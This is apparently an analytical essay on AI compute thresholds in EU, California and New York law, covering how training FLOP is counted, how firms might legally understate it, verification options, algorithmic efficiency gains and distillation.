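The start-up's EU total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP if it includes the RL attempts, just above the threshold, and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it leaves them out, just below it. In both cases, the model is the same and the chips performed 1.18 × 10^25 operations.

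The start-up is far below California's threshold, but a developer ten times larger could fall on either side of it, depending on whether synthetic data counts. Its total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. The EU has an explicit rule for synthetic data but not for RL attempts, while California has one for RL attempts but not for synthetic data.

### Uncertainty, favourable readings and false reports

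The European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run, so the start-up would have to make its first estimate before most of this work began. A developer that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. One that expects to stay below it must keep monitoring its actual and planned compute throughout the model's life, because a later round of RL could push the total over the threshold.

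The estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. If the start-up reports 9.5 × 10^24, the true total could be from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.24 × 10^25. A model can therefore be above the threshold even when its developer's estimate is below it and acceptable.

Some of this uncertainty is genuine, because a developer might not know before training starts whether its chips will achieve 35% or 40% utilisation. With the same chips and hours, the start-up's total would be 1.05 × 10^25 at 40% but 9.2 × 10^24 at 35%. Once the run is over, the developer can resolve much of this uncertainty from its logs.

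Better measurement doesn't resolve understatement that comes from a favourable reading of the rules. The start-up may know exactly how much compute its RL attempts used and still leave them out because the Commission doesn't name them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer that records its reasoning therefore has a defensible position, even if the Commission later rejects it.

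The Commission may never see that reasoning, however. A notification must describe how the developer estimated its compute, but a developer whose own estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to send one. It must still keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, unless it releases the model under a qualifying open-source licence. That exemption covers only models without systemic risk, so an open-weight developer that interprets the rules in its own favour could also avoid the duty to keep the documentation where a regulator would look for the calculation. The Commission still expects all developers to document their assumptions, though.

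False reporting means giving figures the developer knows to be wrong. The start-up would be lying if it claimed to have generated only the 1 trillion synthetic tokens it kept, or if it hid the separate copy it trained on code. The 30% margin wouldn't excuse this, because the margin applies to a developer's best judgement. A developer that believes its total is 1.2 × 10^25 can't report 9.5 × 10^24 on the grounds that the difference is within the margin.

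A developer could understate the compute of a run like this one only to a limited extent without obviously lying. Leaving out the RL attempts lowers the total by about 9%. If the developer also happened to underestimate by the full permitted margin, a run of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could appear just below 10^25. These ambiguities matter most to developers near the threshold, and couldn't hide a run several times larger unless work that the rules exclude or don't name made up much more of the total.

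### When another firm modifies the model

The Commission has a separate rule of thumb for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

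If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, it compares the compute used for its modification with a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission expects few companies to meet the test now, but more to do so as they use more compute for modifications.

The test is relative because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. But near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, whether anyone has to notify the Commission can depend on how the work is divided between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The first company stays below the threshold because it didn't do the extra work, and the second doesn't become a provider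 because it added less than a third of the original compute, so neither has to notify the Commission. If one company had done all the work, it would have had to.

The gap is even larger for big models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the EU's threshold to modify the model and still not meet the one-third test. Meta would still be responsible for the original model, but it couldn't assess changes it didn't know about.

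Developers can't exploit this just by moving the work to a contractor, because the Commission counts anything done on the original provider's behalf. The one-third figure is also only an indication, and the deciding test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But if genuinely independent companies split the work, they could still produce a capable model without any of them having to report its total training compute.

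California adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. On one reading, a small company that lightly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations also has a model above the threshold. The EU's test would not cover that company because it added so little compute.

### Who could check the numbers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU and US compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. The simplest check would be to ask developers for estimates by both methods and compare them. Erben and colleagues recommend this and suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so the comparison would miss small understatements like those in the example. It would also miss a developer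 that altered the inputs to both methods so that the two estimates agreed.

Cloud companies' billing records are better evidence. Ansari considers them usable now, but they don't cover developers with their own data centres or show the total for a customer that splits its work among several cloud companies. Some of the largest developers also own their cloud provider or work closely with it. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would often need cooperation from other governments.

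Billing records also show how long chips were used, but not what they were doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against developers who try to disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier couldn't settle whether RL attempts count as training compute, because that depends on the rule's definition.

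A more direct option is to have chips count operations in a way that their owners can't alter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could record this, but they were designed for debugging, and a chip's owner can access them through its software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

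Auditors with access to training logs could check most of the figures in the example, including the discarded data and the merged copy. But under a law like Illinois's, a developer that wrongly places itself below the threshold wouldn't have to hire an auditor. Employees could report the mistake instead, since the engineers who ran the training know what the company left out. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at AI developers and cloud companies.

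Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, also publishes compute estimates. It counts pre-training and post-training but not supporting work such as generating synthetic data, so its figure for a model can be lower than the EU total even if both are accurate. The difference is usually modest, but Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

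The error in an outside estimate depends on what the developer discloses. An outsider who knew DeepSeek-V3's chip hours but not its utilisation or design could only place its training compute between 2.0 × 10^24 and 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. For many closed models, researchers also have to guess the chips, the hours, or even which earlier model the developer started from. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison of OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o rests on a best guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

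Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Outsiders have had little more information about the closed models of 2026. EU providers must record their training compute in their technical documentation, which they give to regulators on request but don't have to publish.

A regulator could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. This might expose a developer that had left out a large part of its training, but it would also flag developers that had found better methods. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, on a total of only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Because it published the parameters, tokens and chip hours, outsiders could check that its figures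 were consistent. With a closed model, they couldn't tell whether the developer had trained more efficiently or left some training out of its total.

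## Getting more capability from the same training compute

A strong model with low reported training compute looks suspicious only if an honest developer couldn't have trained it with that little. Each year, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and the speed of this improvement determines how long a fixed threshold keeps covering models at that level. Published estimates range from about a 2-fold to a 60-fold improvement per year.

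### Where the gains come from

A fivefold gain in efficiency means that a new method needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match what an older one did with 10^26.

The largest gains have come from architecture, the way a model arranges its calculations. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Almost all current language models are Transformers, which relate the tokens in a passage to one another directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this and later changes contributed. The study varied one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error.

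Most single changes, including the choice of optimiser (the rule for how far to adjust each parameter after each batch of data), gave less than a twofold gain in compute efficiency. The gains also overlap. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

However, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It reached 29-fold at a stricter error target, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023. They calculate a further 3.7-fold gain from balancing model size and data better, after researchers showed in 2022 that earlier advice led to models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them. These two changes make up 88% of the progress they can account for between 2012 and 2023 (measured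 on a logarithmic scale). The result depends heavily on the extrapolation, because their largest test model had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token.

Developers improve data quality by filtering out repetitive or worthless text, so that the model learns more from each token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this. They take a gain of at most threefold from other studies and call it highly uncertain. The creators of one curated dataset claim a tenfold gain.

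Lower-precision arithmetic, such as DeepSeek's 8-bit training, saves money without reducing the number of operations (FLOP). Gundlach and colleagues mention that Flash Attention runs part of a Transformer faster and with less energy, also without changing the number of operations.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, shows how small improvements can add up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. Some of this 33-fold speedup may come from using the chips more fully, so the saving in FLOP may be smaller.

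### How fast the required compute falls

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved about every 16 months. They were unsure whether the trend would extend to other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning.

Language models improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law that separates the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is almost a threefold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly reduction of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Gundlach and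 colleagues added up the individual improvements over the same period and estimated a slower rate of 2.1 times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. A single test is of little use over many years, because early models fail all of it and later ones pass all of it. The team therefore combined 38 tests and 179 models into one scale of capability, then fitted this relationship:

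capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share methods and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

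That figure is fragile because it is based on only three model families. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. Better post-training or more inference-time compute can also raise test scores, so some of the sixfold gain may not come from pre-training. Ho and Denain's team did exclude distilled models, whose own training compute omits the compute used to train the teacher.

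The highest estimates come from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In December 2025 it estimated that the compute needed to match a level of ability that some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This catch-up progress could well be faster than the leaders' own progress, because developers who follow can copy methods the leaders had to discover and may also train on the leaders' outputs.

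If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, performance that took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after ln(10)/ln(r) years.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3 times (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.1 (1.4 to 3.9) |
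| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined test scores | About 6 times (1 to 50) | 1.3 (0.6 to never) |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | Catch-up progress | 16 to 60 times | 0.8 to 0.6 |

The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024. By December 2026, matching the performance that this much compute achieved in June 2024 would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the threefold rate, or about 10^23 at the sixfold rate. The Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

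Catch-up progress is in principle the most relevant measure for lawmakers, because they want to know when other developers can train an equally capable model below the threshold. But the estimates of 16 and 60 may include a good deal of distillation. Rates of 3 to 6 are a safer guide to what better training alone achieves, and even these would cut the required compute tenfold in one to two years.

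### Claude models below the American threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were among the most capable models available. He credited better algorithms. A report by the Chinese newswire 财联社, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), attributes the compute claim to Anthropic itself.

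If the claim is right and Anthropic counts compute the way the laws do, some of the strongest models of 2026 fall below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois chose. However, McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't explain how Anthropic counts. A figure for pre-training alone could be below 10^26 while the total under California's law, which includes RL, is above it. The claim also covers only "most" models, so one or more could be over the threshold, and one is enough to bring Anthropic under the state laws.

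Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had given a much higher figure while objecting to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic supports. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

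A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimates that the run would need at least 200,000 chips and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months. The largest developers could therefore plausibly afford such a run by 2026, but their newest models don't always use the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

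Both claims could be true if other companies, or Anthropic's own largest models, account for the 10^27. Different counting rules could explain part of the gap, but they would explain a tenfold difference only if Anthropic left out several times more work than it counted. If Anthropic matched a competitor's model with a tenth of the compute in the same year, it was ahead by about two years of progress at the threefold rate, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Such a lead is possible, since the published rates are averages across developers and companies keep many of their methods secret, but it is large enough that outsiders should want to see the totals before relying on it.

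In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the log-perplexity of the company's models, a measure of their error in predicting text, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to below 0.8 in 2026. He attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in both research and compute, whereas McCandlish emphasised algorithms.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The sixfold estimate relies on test scores from the same years, so this is another reason to doubt that it measures only more efficient pre-training.

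Anthropic released its own loss curve on the day of McCandlish's statement. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this kind of loss doesn't depend on RL. If Anthropic gave the pre-training compute for each model on the curve, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and data, and how much from larger runs.

### What a threshold adds to the commercial reward

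A year of progress at the threefold rate would cut the compute cost of a 10^26 FLOP run from $140 million to about $47 million, with no loss of performance. The $93 million saved is about thirty times the cost of a ten-person compliance team, and even small efficiency gains are worthwhile at this scale.

The speedrun gives a rough idea of what it costs to find such gains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% increase in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. A 1% saving on a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth $1.4 million. METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and the comparison favours efficiency research because an idea that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one. But even if the research cost a hundred times as much, the company would profit from it without any legal incentive.

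Developers have mostly used better methods to build stronger models rather than to shrink their training runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and Ansari reports that compute for frontier systems doubled about every six months, a similar rate. Ho and Besiroglu's team found that this growth contributed more to performance than better algorithms did. A company that mainly wanted to stay below a threshold would have kept its compute constant and accepted slower progress.

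The combined test scores suggest that, with training compute fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on Ho and Denain's scale, while the frontier has risen by 0.55. A leading developer that kept its runs just below 10^26 would lose about a quarter of a unit each year, and would be a full year behind after a little over two years. This lost capability is V in the decision rule D > V + S, and for a company that sells access to the best models, it could be worth far more than avoiding the duties. The estimate is uncertain, though, and if methods alone add 0.5 units a year, the top of the range, the developer would fall behind by only about 0.05 units a year.

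Anthropic may be in that position. If its algorithms let it reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, it gave up little capability and saved money on the run. It would have had reason to do the same even if California had never passed SB 53. Anthropic also supported that law and now supports a lower threshold, which would be odd if it were designing its models to stay below the threshold.

Compute thresholds also encourage different savings than commercial pressure does, because they are set in operations rather than dollars. Lower-precision arithmetic makes each operation cheaper, so a developer with a fixed budget can perform more operations and is more likely to cross the threshold. A developer concerned mainly with the law would have little use for it, and would invest in methods that reduce the number of operations even if they saved no money. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit training fits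 the commercial motive, which its limited access to chips strengthened.

The timing also suggests that developers didn't need a threshold to pursue efficiency. The estimate that compute needs halved every 8 months covers 2012 to 2023, and the first threshold took effect only in October 2023. The later estimate, a sixfold gain per year, is higher, but its range includes the earlier rate and it measures something different, so it isn't evidence that efficiency research sped up after thresholds took effect.

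A threshold could even slow this research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute growth, including regulatory ones, may hold back algorithmic progress, because the most valuable methods provide much of their benefit in large runs and may look unimpressive in small ones. A company that never trained above 10^26 could miss an improvement that appears only beyond it. None of the current laws prevents developers from training larger models, so this would matter only if many of them chose to stay below the threshold.

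### Whether compute still tracks risk

Efficiency gains weaken compute thresholds even if no developer responds to the rules. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of risk each year. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, and concludes that current thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk.

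Supporters of this argument often cite small models that outperform much larger ones from a few years before. Comparing models by size can exaggerate the gain in efficiency, because halving a model's parameters and doubling its training data leaves training compute about the same. The efficiency estimates compare compute directly, and they still support Hooker's main point. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, a compute threshold that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in 2024 would no longer do so in 2026.

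Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets more from the compute it already has. If efficiency improves sixfold, a company that can afford 10^25 FLOP can do what used to take 6 × 10^25, and one that can afford 10^27 can do what used to take 6 × 10^27. The larger company still has a hundred times as much compute, so it will tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

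On this account, a compute threshold can still identify the developers most likely to reach a new danger first, even though it gradually stops covering older dangers that have come to take little compute to reproduce. Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the case for watching the largest developers, because new methods seem to help large training runs more than small ones. Hooker's objection remains strong against a fixed threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability.

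The performance effect preserves developers' ranking only if they all have access to similar methods. McCandlish's claim suggests they may not. If one company can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP while others use 10^27, secret algorithms can matter as much as a tenfold difference in compute. Anthropic still has a large compute budget, so Pilz, Heim and Brown would be right to expect new abilities from it. But the thresholds apply to each model's training compute, so a developer can be among the biggest buyers of compute while its best model stays below them.

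## Distilling large models into smaller ones

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Distillation instead lets a developer benefit from the compute already used to train a larger teacher model. The student model's official compute total usually leaves out the teacher's training, so a regulator who looks at each model separately may see a low figure for a student that got much of its ability from a far larger training run.

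### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Ordinary pre-training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely.

In distillation, the developer can run the teacher and the student on the same text and adjust the student until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. A loss function measures how far apart they are:

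matching loss = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when p and q are identical.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The matching loss is about 0.085, and training moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ordinary training would show the student only which token was right. The teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the other two were, so the student can learn more from the same text.

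Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who described this method in 2015, also divided both models' logits by a "temperature" T above 1, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. They then combined the matching loss with the ordinary one:

total loss = a × T² × matching loss + (1 − a) × ordinary loss

The developer sets the balance between the two by choosing a. The factor T² stops the matching loss from losing influence as the temperature rises.

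A simpler form of distillation needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a set of questions, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers:

loss = −Σ ln q(next token | question and answer so far)

This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the examples include its written reasoning steps, and the student learns to produce similar ones. A developer can do this with any model whose answers it can collect, even one available only through a paid service.

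Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given capability up to about tenfold.

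That estimate is probably too high for distillation in general. Much of the evidence for it compares the sizes of students and teachers, and smaller students are often weaker. Pistillo and Villalobos also include a comparison at equal performance, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher. At that rate, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^25, rather than the 10^26 implied by a tenfold saving.

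### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had built on DeepSeek-V3 largely through RL, along with six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the smaller models. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem in a large set, mostly in maths and coding, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them taken from V3's training data. It then fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the whole set, without RL.

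DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much without a teacher. It used RL to train Qwen2.5-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model that one of the students was built from, for more than 10,000 steps on maths, coding and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American high-school maths competition, MATH-500 is a broader set of maths problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

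| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B trained by RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on every test, by almost 26 percentage points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. The RL model scored about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have chosen an unusually weak comparison. But the experiment tested only one RL method, and a better one might close some of the gap.

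### How much compute the student added

DeepSeek reports 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. It trained each student on them two or three times. With two passes, the architecture method gives:

6 × 32 billion × 8.6 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Three passes would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, one four-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and cost about $3,500 at $2 per chip-hour. These figures cover only the fine-tuning. The student's full total should also include the compute Alibaba used to pre-train the base model.

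The RL run probably took more compute than distillation. DeepSeek generated 512 attempts per step, each up to 32,768 tokens long. If the average attempt was 5,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them for 10,000 steps would take about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. On that assumption, distillation gave the better result with between a quarter and two fifths of the compute, and the difference would be larger if the attempts were longer.

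Generating the examples with the teacher also took little compute. The text that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write. The discarded solutions add an unknown amount, but DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create the data, enough for at most about 1.8 × 10^22 operations at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to fine-tune the student. A rule that counts the compute for generating examples would therefore add little to the total for a student like this one, but the total could rise greatly if the rule also counts the teacher's training.

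### What distillation can't supply

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against GPT-4o's 49.9%, and its score on LiveCodeBench was about half of GPT-4o's. A small model can apparently learn how to work through maths problems without gaining the broader knowledge that other tasks need. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the students' results only in maths, science and coding, so it gives little idea of how much of R1's ability they picked up in other areas.

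Imitation also limits how good the student can become. The matching loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so minimizing it doesn't push the student to improve on the teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student scored below R1 on all four tests. A developer can train a student further with RL. DeepSeek didn't do this but expected it to help substantially. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related method called kickstarting, in which a student learns from both its teachers and its own attempts. In one experiment, the student needed only about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and it eventually exceeded that agent's final performance by 42%. The experiment used RL agents, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

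Distillation also requires someone to train the larger teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company can use distillation to catch up with leading developers cheaply but needs other methods to surpass them.

### Whether the teacher's compute counts

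Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into the student's training, the teacher's training and the generation of the teacher's outputs. The EU and the American states all count the student's training, but they differ on how they treat the rest.

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the AI Act had no explicit rule on distillation. Under the European Commission's later guidelines, a developer doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model but must count the compute used to generate private examples with it.

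The guidelines aren't binding, and the Act's Recital 111 is broader, covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". If a company trained a teacher solely to distil it, a regulator could argue that the teacher's training fits that description. The argument would be much weaker if the company also sold the teacher.

Matching probabilities raises a harder problem, because the teacher may have to process all of the student's training text. Suppose a developer pre-trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher on the same text takes another 1.5 × 10^25. Counting the teacher's compute raises the student's total from less than half of the EU's threshold to almost twice the threshold. The Commission's general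 rule, to count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, favours including the teacher's compute. A developer could argue that probabilities aren't synthetic data, since the teacher writes no new text.

The EU's rule for modified models also leaves out student models like DeepSeek's. Generating the training examples for the 32-billion-parameter student and fine-tuning it took at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses enough compute, and the lowest threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

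California's SB 53 doesn't mention teachers or their outputs. It adds the compute used for later modifications to the compute used to train the earlier model. A separately trained student is not a modified version of its teacher, so the most natural reading excludes the teacher's training compute. But if the developer made the student by removing layers from the teacher and training what was left, the teacher could be considered the earlier model, and its compute would then count.

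### New York's distillation clause

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislators passed in June 2025, also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. The bill's text, published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output, which covers both methods above.

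The Act's distillation clause covered less than its wording suggests. At $2 per chip-hour, the clause's threshold of $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model cost less than a thousandth of that threshold. The Act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but no legal duties.

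The clause mainly affected companies that already had duties for a teacher model, because it extended those duties to their larger student models. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original Act required yearly independent audits and prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the clause, a company couldn't have avoided that prohibition by releasing a dangerous student in place of its teacher.

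The amendments of March 2026 removed the clause, along with the audits and the release prohibition. When Governor Hochul signed the original Act, she objected that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the state's new AI office to recommend any changes to the law in yearly reports from January 2028, so the office could propose restoring the clause.

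### When the developer already has duties for the teacher

Those who reject the charge of evasion mainly argue that a company distilling its own large model is still covered by the law, because it has already trained a model above the threshold. New York's law supports this argument, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases one. If the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, its safety framework must cover the risks of using the model internally, and so must the reports it normally sends the state every three months.

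But those duties apply to the teacher. A company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, and a student below 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model. The duty to report critical safety incidents has the same limit. If the company keeps the teacher private and sells only the student, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for either, and an incident that involves only the student appears to fall outside the reporting duty. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have few duties left, though it would still have to report incidents involving the teacher and couldn't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

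The reply is weaker in the EU, where most duties apply to models on the market. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never sells or uses it in the EU, and then releases a student there that is nearly as capable but falls below the threshold. He doubts this would work reliably, because the Act also allows the Commission to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other indicators. Classifying the student would then depend on the Commission noticing it, whereas the presumption applies automatically to a model above the threshold.

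Pistillo and Villalobos call an unreleased model of this kind an "incognito" teacher, and note that the strategy's success depends on whether regulators check models that companies use only internally. They propose either covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the teacher is private, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first remedy fits the problem better, because a tenfold reduction is based on the largest compute saving in every case and would cover students of weak teachers along with students of strong ones.

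The reply fails when another company owns the teacher model. A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duties as a teacher's developer, however capable its student model is. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the BLADE Act, a US Senate bill that would require the government to identify foreign companies that distil American models illegally. The bill targets copying and would not change the thresholds.

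### Why developers distil without a threshold

Developers distil large models mainly because small ones are cheaper and faster to run. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI.

One reason to distill a large model is that a smaller one needs less memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least nine of them. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fits on one. The smallest distilled model takes less than a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter, small enough for a phone, where it can run offline without sending the user's data elsewhere.

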